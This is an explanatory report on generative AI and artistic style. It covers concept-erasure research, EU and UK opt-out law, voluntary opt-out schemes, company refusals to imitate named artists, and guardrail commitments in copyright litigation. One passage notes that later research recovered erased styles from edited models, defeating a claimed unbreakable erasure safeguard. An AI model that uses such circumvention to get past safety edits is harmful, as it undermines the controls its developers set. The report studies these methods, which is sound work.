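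The second part of ArtSavant explains its results in words. It labels each picture with tags from a list of 260 and looks for combinations found in only one artist's work. For example, it found "boats, Dutch influences, smooth texture/application" only in the work of the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael. This part is less accurate, naming the right artist 61.6% of the time, but a judge or jury could follow it.

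Boats are a subject rather than a feature of style, though. Vera's combination would probably include harbours, so the tool could miss the desert market. The 20.2% figure may have a related problem, because the prompts reused the titles of real paintings. The generated pictures therefore often shared subjects with the originals, and the classifier may have recognised some artists partly by what they painted.

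Zhang, Fan and colleagues built *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a set of test pictures, to separate style from subject. They also worried that the classifiers used to check erasure were unreliable. One classifier recognised 85.4% of the styles in real paintings but only 56.7% in pictures that a model had generated, so a failure to recognise Van Gogh after erasure might be due to the classifier rather than the erasure. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and had a commercial service redraw each one in 60 styles. On pictures from a model trained on this collection, a classifier was right 98% of the time.

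The test has four steps:

1. Train Stable Diffusion further on the collection until it can draw all the styles and objects well.
2. Erase one style with the method under test.
3. Ask for pictures in the erased style, and check how often the classifier still recognises it.
4. Ask for the other 59 styles and for the 20 objects, and check that the classifier recognises those as well as before.

The fourth step matters because a model that produced only grey noise would pass the third. Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on seven measures, and none was best on all seven. The collection makes such comparisons fairer, but its styles are software effects applied the same way to every photograph. Vera changed from watercolour to ink during her career, so her style would be harder to erase and the result harder to check.

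### Damage to other artists' styles

Erasing one artist's style can spoil pictures in the style of another. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) found that two methods which steer the generator away from a style, without changing the weights, harmed pictures in the styles of Picasso and Monet and failed to remove Van Gogh's style completely. Two stronger methods removed it but noticeably damaged pictures in Monet's style. The paper's own method, AdaVD, did better at both removing Van Gogh's style and preserving the others.

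In July 2026, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* improved on AdaVD with a method called CARE. When the target was Van Gogh, the score for how well the pictures matched his name fell from 24.87 with AdaVD to 23.63 with CARE. A second score measures damage to the styles the model should have kept, so lower is better. It fell from 6.82 to 5.86 for Picasso, from 2.66 to 2.44 for Monet and from 6.84 to 4.80 for Caravaggio, but rose from 8.36 to 8.59 for Andy Warhol. When the target was Picasso, telling the generator to avoid his name removed more of his style than CARE did, but it pushed several damage scores above 90.

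These are clear improvements in preserving other styles. They are weaker evidence that the erased style has gone, because a fall from 24.87 to 23.63 doesn't show whether Vera's followers would still recognise her work. The test also used five of the most famous painters in history, and models have plenty of examples of their work. The style of an illustrator with 200 pictures might be easier to erase, since the model has fewer examples of it, or harder to separate from the styles of other people who draw harbours in ink. Progress has also been uneven across methods. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) found that closed-form methods still differ in how well they isolate the target without harming unrelated features.

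Gandikota and Materzyńska's team claimed in 2023 that nobody could circumvent their erasure method, even with access to the model's weights. Later work, including *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), recovered erased styles from edited models.

### Five gaps between unlearning and what artists want

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what the methods can do. They discuss copyright, privacy and safety, but all five mismatches apply to style.

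Suppressing an output is no substitute for removing the training data. If Vera objects, as Karla Ortiz does, that a developer trained on her pictures without asking, then stopping the model from responding to her name does not address her complaint. A filter might even add to it, because the filter has to recognise her style to block it and would probably have to learn that style from her pictures.

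Removing the data does not reliably suppress the output either. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw Mickey Mouse because he appears in some of the personal photographs among them. Pictures by Vera's fans and imitators could teach a model her style in the same way. A developer that deleted only her 200 pictures might leave the style largely intact, but if it also deleted every harbour scene with thick outlines, it would remove the work of many people who had never heard of her.

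This also affects the argument about market harm. Vera wants to show that the generator imitates her less well without her pictures, and the obvious test is to train a second model without them and compare the two. Bogen and colleagues warn against similar comparisons in infringement cases. Copies of the artist's work, or works derived from it, may remain in the second model's training data, and two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures by chance.

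Researchers usually judge an erasure by looking at the pictures a model produces in response to test prompts, which shows how it responds to those prompts but not what its weights still contain. Users can also supply what the edit removed by describing Vera's line and colours in the prompt instead of naming her.

A change to the model also cannot control what people do with its pictures. The seller of the mountain railway picture could put Vera's name on any picture of a railway, including one from a model that had never learned anything about her.

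Finally, unlearning has side effects, as Monet's pictures show. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, argues that many studies never define their target precisely enough to say when they have removed too much. It recommends that every request specify which prompts it covers, how to tell whether the target is present, and what the model must keep. It expects most of the damage to fall close to the target's boundary, which for Vera means other ink illustrators and the 1970s posters that share her colours. To write such a specification for Vera, an engineer would need the definition of her style that courts and legislators have failed to find.

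Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made a reasonable effort at unlearning, since no method will give perfect results. That advice helps where the law requires suppression. No copyright rule requires a developer to suppress Vera's style, so there is no legal standard for a reasonable effort.

### Style removal as "copyright protection"

Readers of the technical papers could easily get the mistaken impression that copyright protects artistic styles. The paper on Erased Stable Diffusion opens with a concern about "copyrighted artistic styles". *UnlearnCanvas* refers to "copyrighted information like artistic styles". Kumari and colleagues mention models that imitate living artists and models that reproduce training pictures, then ask how to remove "such copyrighted concepts or images". The survey by Feng and colleagues lists "copyright and style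 protection" as a single application.

In the ArtSavant paper, Moayeri and colleagues, who include a law professor, say that copyright does not protect an artist's style. Yet they write of "style infringement" and hope the tool will help artists argue their case in court. The tool might help if Congress passed the CREATOR Act, but even then it would show which features a classifier associates with an artist, while the bill's test is which features the public associates with that artist.

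Some of this is only loose wording. The first papers appeared in March 2023, two months after the *Andersen* artists sued, when no one could know how the courts would respond. But the wording suggests that these methods protect developers from copyright claims, which they mostly don't address. If a developer removed the link between Vera's name and her look, a user who asked for a ferry at night and a woman with a lantern might still get an infringing near copy of *The Ferry*.

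The choice of test artists shows the same confusion. Van Gogh is the standard test case, often alongside Monet, Rembrandt and Caravaggio. Copyright in their paintings has expired or never existed, so removing Van Gogh's style from a model protects nobody's copyright.

Kumari and colleagues ran one experiment directly relevant to copyright. They took eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce particular training pictures and edited the model so that it no longer did. The average share of results that closely matched the original pictures fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. A developer worried about infringement would learn more from this test than from any of the experiments on style, but the developer has to know which pictures the model reproduces before it can stop the model from reproducing them.

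### A test based on EU law

Scharrenberg and Sun (June 2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, argue that copyright law in the European Union covers some stylistic choices and that developers should test for them. Their framework, PSALM, compares a text from a language model with a passage from an existing book. Six of its parts score similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. Four others check for reasons the similarity might be lawful, such as parody, pastiche or the use of stock elements. Another language model does the scoring, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical).

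Researchers fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into English or modern Dutch, and then used an unlearning method to make it forget roughly 130 of them. Before fine-tuning, the model's average score for style and voice on those passages was 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Fine-tuning raised the scores to nearly 1. After unlearning, the model no longer reproduced any of the passages word for word, but its scores for style and voice fell only to between about 0.25 and 0.35. The passages it was supposed to remember still scored about 0.85.

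Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that traces of style remain after unlearning has removed literal copies. That may be right, but their comparison with the original model is weak because the prompts were different. The original model was given general themes, while the later versions were given the training questions, which described particular scenes and asked for them "in the style of" the book or its author. Those details alone could make the answers more similar. The near-perfect scores after fine-tuning are also weak evidence about style, because the model was mostly repeating the passages, and a copied passage has the style of the original.

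The legal side is debatable too. PSALM scores writing style by comparing habits that run through everything an author writes, such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and largely ignores what the text is about. The EU furniture rulings require recognisable creative elements of a particular work, and a preference for short sentences would hardly qualify. Its test for pastiche looks for a tribute without mockery, although the EU's highest court also allows humorous and critical engagement. Scharrenberg and Sun accept that legal experts still need to check whether the scores reliably indicate infringement. So far they have compared the scores with 50 pairs of texts they prepared themselves.

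The scores for characters, plot and scenes are closer to what copyright protects. They also fell sharply after unlearning, to between about 0.15 and 0.35, but the scoring model still rated the characters in some answers as very similar to those in the source. A developer could use these PSALM scores to find stories that take a novelist's characters without repeating her sentences, which a search for matching words would miss.

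## What can an artist withhold by opting out?

An opt-out keeps Vera's pictures out of the training data, whereas concept erasure starts after a model has learned from them. People also use "opt-out" for a request that a product stop responding to an artist's name, and Vera might well make both requests at once.

If an artist opts her works out of training and the developer complies, it leaves her files out of its next dataset, but the model trained on that dataset can still learn her style from other people's files. If she opts her name out of prompts, the model doesn't change, and users can describe her style instead of naming her. These requests cover only copies of particular pictures and the use of her name, so a company could honour both and still sell pictures in her style.

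European Union law gives the first request legal force. The second mostly depends on the company's goodwill.

### The European rule

The EU rule combines a 2019 copyright directive with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes most of the steps:

1. Copying a work normally requires the owner's permission, and developers copy works to train models.
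2. Article 4 of the directive makes an exception for text and data mining. It lets anyone, including a company, copy works for that purpose if they have lawful access to them.
3. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the use of the work in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice for work that is online.
4. A developer that wants to mine a reserved work then needs the owner's permission.
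5. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a copyright policy. The policy must include finding and obeying these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology.
6. Companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 have promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. They have also promised to obey other suitable machine-readable notices.

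The duty in the fifth step applies to every provider, whether or not it signed the code.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the directive's definition of mining, which covers automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". This comes close to describing how a model learns a style. Vera's reservation therefore stops a developer from copying her pictures to look for patterns in them, but it gives her no claim over the same pattern if the developer finds it in pictures whose owners reserved nothing.

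The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether the exception covers the training of generative AI. In *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, wrote on 3 November 2026 that the exception generally permits training. He also advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does not bind them, and he called some of his views on those questions provisional. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending.

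If the court eventually disagreed with him, Vera would be better off than with any opt-out, because without the exception developers would need her permission even if she had never objected.

### What counts as machine-readable

The main test of an opt-out so far is *Kneschke v. LAION*. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, the non-profit that compiled the lists of captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. In late 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website and used software to check whether the caption matched the picture. The agency's terms of use barred automated programs, but the ban was written in ordinary English.

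Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in 2024 because it considered the copying scientific research. It also suggested that the agency's terms might count as a valid opt-out. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains that the judges wanted a reservation to be explicit and to specify the content and use it covered, but did not require the words "text and data mining". They thought ordinary prose might count as machine-readable if software could understand it.

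On 10 December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court also ruled for LAION, but it rejected the opt-out because of its form. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the court accepted that a reservation by the agency could in principle benefit the photographer. However, it required a notice that a machine can both perceive and interpret, as Freshfields explains. Kneschke had not proved that technology able to interpret such terms reliably was widely available in late 2021.

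The answer could be different for a picture downloaded today. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reads the judgment as setting a standard that changes with technology, so a plain sentence might now be enough to opt out. Current chatbots can understand "do not train AI on these pictures". A developer could still argue that a crawler visiting billions of pages cannot reasonably run a language model on every set of terms, so Vera would be safer with both a sentence and a standard technical notice. The case is now before the German Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

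Even a valid opt-out notice would not have won Kneschke the case, because the appeal court also held that LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. A research group may therefore put *The Ferry* in a dataset over Vera's objection. A company that later copies the picture for a commercial model would need its own legal basis, and her opt-out would matter again.

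### Where to put the notice

Owners and developers have not agreed on which notices a crawler must look for. The methods differ most in what happens when somebody else reposts a picture:

| Method | Where the notice is | What happens if a fan reposts *The Ferry* |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | In a file on Vera's website | Her file does not cover the fan's website |
| TDMRep, a protocol begun by French publishers | On her website or its pages | Her notice stays behind on her website |
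| Metadata in formats such as IPTC or C2PA | Inside or attached to the picture file | The notice travels with the file unless somebody removes it |
| A fingerprint registry, which the Commission is studying | In a central database that recognises the picture | A developer that checks the database can find the match |

CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata because it has carried rights information with photographs for more than 20 years. *Copyright & AI* (2026), from a technology-industry lobby, replies that websites routinely strip metadata and that anyone can alter it. Both points are correct and are a good reason to use several methods together. The lobby prefers robots.txt, which suits a newspaper with its own website much better than an illustrator whose pictures are mostly on social networks, where she cannot edit the file.

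The Commission planned to settle the matter with a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols. It held a first workshop on 2 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). Participants disagreed, and the Commission delayed the second workshop. On 19 October, Creative Commons complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools. It asked for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

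The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a shared vocabulary that website owners could use in robots.txt to state their preferences about AI. In slides from a meeting, W3C (2025), another standards body, asked whether that vocabulary would overlap with TDMRep. The vocabulary matters because an owner may want to stay in search results while refusing AI training, and a notice that only blocks a crawler can make that difficult.

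The Commission ordered a study of a registry that would recognise pictures by their content. The study found existing opt-outs fragmented and often ineffective, according to Pinsent Masons. Such a registry would help most with reposts. A fingerprint of *The Ferry* would identify copies, perhaps including cropped ones, but not a fan's new drawing of a different harbour. If engineers loosened the match enough to catch that drawing, the registry would start to block other illustrators' work.

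### Enforcement in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules require developers to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

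The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request is an early step, well before any finding that a company ignored an artist's opt-out. The office's task is also harder until the Commission publishes its list, because a company can say that it obeyed robots.txt and had no duty to look for the particular notice Vera used.

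The rules themselves may change. The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, and its latest copyright consultation closed on 3 November.

### Britain and the United States

Britain nearly adopted a similar system. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government consulted on four options and said it preferred a copyright exception for AI training that rights owners could opt out of. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that 3% of the more than 10,000 people who responded supported that plan.

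The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, reconsidered the four options. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the government no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out and had no preferred option, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*. The government plans to gather more evidence on licensing and transparency, and to watch what other countries do.

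An opt-out improves an artist's position only if the law would otherwise allow the copying. Britain's existing exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copied Vera's pictures in Britain to train a commercial model would already need her permission. The abandoned plan would have let the company copy them unless she objected, which explains why so many artists opposed what looked like a new right.

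The United States has no statutory opt-out because it has no statutory exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use instead. If a court finds that training is fair use, Vera's objection does not make it unlawful. If the court finds that it is not, the developer needed her permission even if she never objected. The U.S. Copyright Office opposed an opt-out system in its May 2025 report because copyright normally requires users to get the owner's consent, whether or not the owner has announced a refusal.

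The AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to take European reservations into account, even if the company is American. It is less clear whether Vera could sue under European copyright law over copying that took place entirely in California.

### Spawning and OpenAI's promises

Without a law on opting out, American artists have depended on voluntary schemes. The best known came from Spawning, a start-up founded by artists and technologists. In 2022 it opened a website called Have I Been Trained?, where people could search the LAION data for their pictures and mark them for exclusion. Stability AI agreed that December to honour the requests when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.

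By March 2023, Spawning had counted more than 80 million opted-out pictures, most of which came through partner platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. That is a large number for a voluntary scheme, but only about 3.5% of the 2.3 billion captioned pictures in one LAION dataset used for early versions of Stable Diffusion. It also reflects the choices of large platforms more than the number of artists who objected. LAION's data consists of links to pictures, so an artist who marked one copy of a print could easily miss another copy at a different web address.

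The scheme could not change the earlier models, whose weights were already public. Its effect on later ones is hard to establish. The opt-outs may help explain why Su and colleagues found that artists' names had so little effect in SD3.5, but the names also had little effect in FLUX, which another company made. The EU consultation on opt-outs still included Spawning's registry, as the response from the German industry association Bitkom (2026) shows.

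OpenAI offered its own opt-out form in autumn 2023, when it released DALL·E 3. Artists had to submit each picture they wanted left out, with a description. Vera would have had to do this 200 times. For large collections, OpenAI recommended using robots.txt to block its crawler, but this helps only with websites the artist controls. Both methods applied to future training.

In May 2024 OpenAI promised a better tool called Media Manager, which would let owners identify their works and say whether OpenAI could use them for training. OpenAI said this would require new machine-learning research to recognise copyrighted text, pictures, sound and video across many sources. It aimed to have the tool in place by 2025 but missed that date. The plan resembled the fingerprint registry that the Commission later studied, and would have had the same limit, because recognising Vera's works is a different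 task from recognising her style.

### Sora 2 and the difference a character makes

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025. Shortly before, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had told studios and talent agencies that copyrighted characters could appear in the videos unless the owners objected. Users soon made clips of characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants.

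This opt-out applied to output, unlike an opt-out from training or a block on a name. A studio that objected could have OpenAI keep its character out of new videos without changing the model's training data.

On 3 October, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would give owners more detailed control over characters. He compared this control with the app's opt-in rule for real people's likenesses. The change moved some of the work from the owner to OpenAI, though Altman warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

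It did not satisfy the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include Studio Ghibli. In a letter of 27 October, CODA asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora 2's output. CODA said that Japanese law generally requires prior permission and that nobody can avoid liability by offering to handle objections afterwards.

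CODA's argument is strong for videos that reproduce a Japanese character. It is less certain for training, because Japan has a broad exception for the copying it involves. CODA tried to connect training to output by suggesting that this copying might infringe when the output reproduced or closely resembled particular works.

Character owners had much more leverage over Sora 2 than Vera has over an image generator, because copyright can protect a character even in scenes its owner never drew. A new video of Pikachu in a desert may infringe even if no frame matches an existing cartoon, whereas a new creature drawn with Ghibli's soft colours and painted skies copies only a style. OpenAI's concession therefore covered characters, and an owner could not have used it to withhold the Ghibli look.

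Under such a system, Vera might be able to withhold only the woman with the lantern. If the woman qualifies as a protected character, Vera would have a copyright argument against a company that refused her request to keep the woman out of its pictures, but she would have no such argument about the skies behind the woman.

### After Vera opts out all 200 pictures

Suppose Vera puts opt-out notices on her website and in the files of all 200 of her pictures, and a developer obeys every one. The web also contains 140 reposts captioned with her name and 90 fan drawings labelled "in the style of Vera". If the developer finds no notice on any of them, its next model can learn from 230 pictures connected with her name. That is more than the 198 that Verma and colleagues estimated two older models needed to imitate a modern style. Their threshold is only a rough guide, because a model may learn a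 clumsy version of her line from fan drawings, and newer models may need more or fewer examples.

The 140 reposts are copies of her work, so she has rights over them. She could argue that her reservation applies to the work wherever it appears, or that the developer had no lawful access to a pirated copy. A developer would reply that it could not recognise an unlabelled picture on someone else's page as hers. Asking websites to remove the reposts is slow, but it relies on ordinary copyright law and doesn't depend on what a crawler reads.

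She cannot opt out the 90 fan drawings. If they copy no protected expression from a particular picture, their copyright belongs to the fans, and only the fans can reserve it. Some fans may be happy for AI companies to use their work.

Vera also can't control what other people write about her work. If a reviewer writes that she draws tiny people under huge rust-coloured skies, that description is a useful prompt, and the model can learn each of those features from other artists. Her opt-out doesn't stop a user from uploading one of her prints and asking for something similar.

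If she suspects that a developer ignored her notices, the AI Act gives her little information. Providers must list the top 10% of the internet domains from which they collected data (smaller companies list fewer), and an illustrator's personal website is unlikely to be among them. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell owners on request about their use of works from a particular domain. She can also complain to the AI Office through its new public tool, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. The office can investigate the company's copyright policy, but to get compensation she would need to bring a copyright claim in a national court and prove that somebody copied her pictures.

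Dated copies of her notices would help with such a claim, since Kneschke lost partly over whether machines could read such a notice in 2021. She should also ask any gallery or agency that shows her work to reserve the rights on its own website. She can only ask the people who make fan drawings to leave her name out of their captions. If they did, a future model would be less likely to connect her name with her style, but people who liked the drawings would no longer learn whose work had inspired them.

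## Are company refusals becoming rules that the law never set?

When OpenAI declines to draw like Vera, it makes a decision about its own product. That decision starts to work as a general rule once other people plan around it. Suppose every large company refuses her name for years, illustrators and users come to expect this, and newspapers criticise the one company that still accepts it. Suppose also that judges and the people who write contracts treat refusal as what a responsible developer does. Vera would then have something close to a right in her style, although no legislature or court had created one.

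The record so far meets these conditions only in part:

| What a norm needs | Evidence for one | Evidence against one |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies adopt it | ChatGPT and Perplexity refuse some authors' styles, and Adobe Stock bans artists' names in prompts | Gemini, Claude and Copilot imitated living authors in July 2026 |
| It lasts | OpenAI announced its rule on living artists in 2023 and repeated it in 2025 | Its 2026 image system cards omit the rule, and journalists noticed ChatGPT's refusals for prose only in July |
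| Users and artists expect it | Some artists have asked for it | Some users complained when ChatGPT began to refuse |
| People criticise departures | Artists sued Midjourney partly over its list of names | Gemini's compliance attracted less attention than ChatGPT's refusals |
| Contracts, courts or legislators rely on it | Adobe Stock makes it a condition of selling there | No court has treated it as a duty, and the CREATOR Act would not require it |

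Evidence is scarcest on what people expect. The Reddit users whose complaints Keverenge mentions evidently expected ChatGPT to keep imitating authors. But a handful of complaints is weak evidence about users in general, and artists who demand refusals may not expect to get them. A survey could ask both groups whether they expect a generator to accept a living artist's name, and whether they think the law allows it to.

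OpenAI has also moved in both directions, allowing studio styles in 2025 and becoming stricter about authors in 2026. Openly released models make a general rule even harder to establish, because people can run them without a company's filter. Even if every commercial chatbot refused requests that named Vera, people could still use these models.

### How caution can expand the law

A practice can change the law before everyone adopts it. *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, by the law professor James Gibson (2007), describes how this happens without a new statute or a landmark case. In his example, a documentary maker films a former factory worker in Cleveland, who sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a copy of *Newsweek* in front of the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. Fair use probably covers the song, the magazine cover and the building, but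 nobody can guarantee the filmmaker that it does.

If a filmmaker wrongly decides that she doesn't need a licence, a court may stop the film and award damages far above the price of one. Even if she is right, her distributor and insurer want proof of permission. One film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

Gibson used invented figures to show what follows:

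1. In the first year, a user has an 80% chance of winning on fair use. He buys a licence anyway, because he cannot afford the other 20%.
2. Other users do the same, and by the third year there is an active market in such licences.
3. In the fourth year, somebody refuses to pay. Courts treat lost licence fees in an established market as harm to the copyright owner, so his chance of winning has fallen to about 20%.
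4. Uses that once seemed perfectly safe now look doubtful, people start to buy licences for those too, and the cycle begins again.

Gibson calls this process doctrinal feedback and its result rights accretion. It can happen without anyone behaving badly. He points to a 1996 case in which publishers had persuaded most copy shops to pay them for the course packs the shops made for university students. One shop refused and lost in court, partly because its competitors were paying.

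Thirteen years later, Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, corrected parts of the theory. He had put too much weight on fear, since even a user who doesn't mind risk will often find a licence cheaper than a lawyer. He says he advises his own consulting clients to buy licences in cases he is fairly confident they would win. He had also underestimated users' ability to resist. Documentary makers wrote a joint code on fair use and persuaded insurers to accept it. Some judges have resisted too. In 2006 the Second Circuit said that an owner cannot block a fair use simply by selling licences for it.

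### Has anybody bought a licence for a style?

Gibson's process depends on licences, and a refusal does not create one. When ChatGPT declines to write like Stephen King, nobody pays King, so a later judge has no price to consider. The theory therefore matters for style only if companies also start paying to imitate it, and the nearest examples are in music.

Universal Music Group (2025) announced in October that it had settled its copyright suit against Udio, which makes an AI music generator, and licensed recordings and songs to it for a new platform. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, told users they would be able to make new music in an artist's "distinct style", within limits the artist sets. Udio stopped downloads from its existing service the same day.

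According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* (May 2026), the app works only with artists and songwriters who have opted in, and users must pick a particular artist and song. One mode makes a cover in another artist's style, such as a Taylor Swift song as Charli XCX might perform it. The participating artist's rights holder owns the result. Users pay a subscription and cannot take the songs out of the app. An executive at the music publisher Kobalt said songwriters would earn significantly more than they do from ordinary streaming.

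Udio had by then made similar agreements with Warner, Kobalt, Believe and Merlin, which represents independent labels, while Sony was still suing it. Udio's rival Suno followed in September, releasing models developed with Warner, BMG and Believe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno will retire all its earlier models under its settlement with Warner. The new models let users make music "inspired by" the licensed work of participating artists, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. Universal and the voice company ElevenLabs launched a music platform the same week. Angelo (2026) observes in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* that such deals turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

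These are real licences, and Udio openly advertises style as part of what it offers, but none of these accounts gives a separate price for style. The imagined Swift cover uses a copyrighted song, a singer's name and probably her voice, and the model behind it was trained on licensed recordings. Udio would have good reason to seek permission for most of that even if anyone could use a style without permission.

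Universal's promises to its own artists are narrower than Udio's advertising. Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio and signed AI deals* reports that Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff the company would ask artists before AI imitates their voices, and songwriters before AI reuses elements of their songs. Neither promise covers software that borrows a singer's phrasing and arrangements but uses a different voice.

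Adobe's trial of a service that would sell pictures in participating artists' styles came closer to a market in style itself. But an artist would presumably also supply her name and a set of her pictures, so the fee would cover those as well as her style.

### What a market in Vera's style would change

Suppose ten AI companies pay Vera for a "Vera mode" over the next few years, and an eleventh offers one without asking. The ten contracts would not give her a copyright claim over the desert market, because they don't change what the picture contains. Gibson himself notes that the idea–expression distinction, unlike fair use, doesn't depend on whether a licensing market exists.

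The contracts could help her in a dispute over training. If the eleventh company had copied her 200 pictures, it would need a fair use defence, and she could point to ten companies that had paid. Judges have been wary of this argument so far. In March 2025 a California court refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics while a lawsuit continued, and it called the alleged harm to an emerging market for training licences speculative, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Each new deal makes such harm a little harder to dismiss as speculative. Gibson predicted this kind of expansion, but it would give artists more control over copying for training, and control over style only as a by-product.

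Refusals themselves could matter for the use of her name, because trademark law depends on what consumers believe, and Gibson argues that consumers learn from what they see. His companion essay, *Accidental Rights* (2007), gives the example of logos that television producers blur when they have no permission to show them. Viewers get used to the blurring and start to assume that a visible logo means the owner agreed. If the owner did not agree, that assumption is the kind of confusion trademark law forbids, so the owner gains a stronger claim and producers blur more.

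Having a chatbot decline to use an artist's name is much like blurring a logo. Users who often see one product refuse, and see that another pays artists, may conclude that a named style appears only with the artist's consent. An accurate label such as "in the style of Vera" would then suggest that she had approved the picture. This would strengthen her false endorsement claim even though the statute had not changed. Gibson thinks the right of publicity could expand in the same way, because it also depends on what people think needs permission.

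There is little sign that company refusals are becoming rules of this kind. The complaints about ChatGPT suggest that some users still think of an author's name as an ordinary instruction. Trademark law also has defences for people who use a name descriptively, as the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet pointed out in her reply to Gibson. But the reasons a chatbot gives for refusing may mislead people more than the refusal itself. Gibson objects to American football broadcasts that claim to forbid any "accounts of the game" without the league's consent, because people who hear such claims often enough come to think copyright is broader than it is. ChatGPT's remark about Agatha Christie's copyright could have the same effect.

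### Content ID

YouTube shows how a private copyright system can grow beyond what the law requires and last. Since 2007, its Content ID system has compared uploaded videos with reference files from copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its viewing figures.

American law requires much less. A website that hosts users' material can avoid liability for their infringements if it removes material promptly after a proper notice and meets some other conditions. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that the statute does not require the website to look for infringement. YouTube looks for it anyway, and its software can match a clip that a court would consider fair use.

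Content ID meets the conditions for a norm far better than any refusal to imitate a style does. It has lasted nearly twenty years, and video makers plan around it. The EU has since made something similar a legal requirement. Under its 2019 copyright directive, large sharing platforms must make their best efforts, in line with "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out works that owners have identified. The practice of the biggest platforms therefore helps define what the law requires of the others.

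YouTube's Content ID can compare an upload with a recording, but a comparable system for style would have no file containing only Vera's style to check images against. YouTube uploaders can dispute a match. If the owner persists, the dispute can move into the statutory procedure, where the owner eventually has to sue or let the video return. OpenAI's published image policies describe no such route for someone whose request for Vera's style ChatGPT has declined.

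### The Concord agreement

A lawsuit over lyrics shows more directly how a voluntary safeguard can become an obligation. In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, naming 500 songs whose lyrics they said it had infringed. Anthropic had already added guardrails that it said were meant to stop its Claude models from producing infringing text. The publishers asked the court to order Anthropic to keep them.

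Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides settle this point, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024). They did, and she signed the result on 2 January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) contains three commitments:

- Anthropic keeps its guardrails on current models and applies consistent ones to new models. It may change them, but not in ways that make them materially less effective.
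- While the case lasts, the publishers may report that lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must investigate and answer in writing, either with a plan and a date or with a clear statement that it will not act.
- The court can enforce the agreement.

Before that day Anthropic could have weakened its filters whenever it liked. Afterwards it risked a court's intervention if it did.

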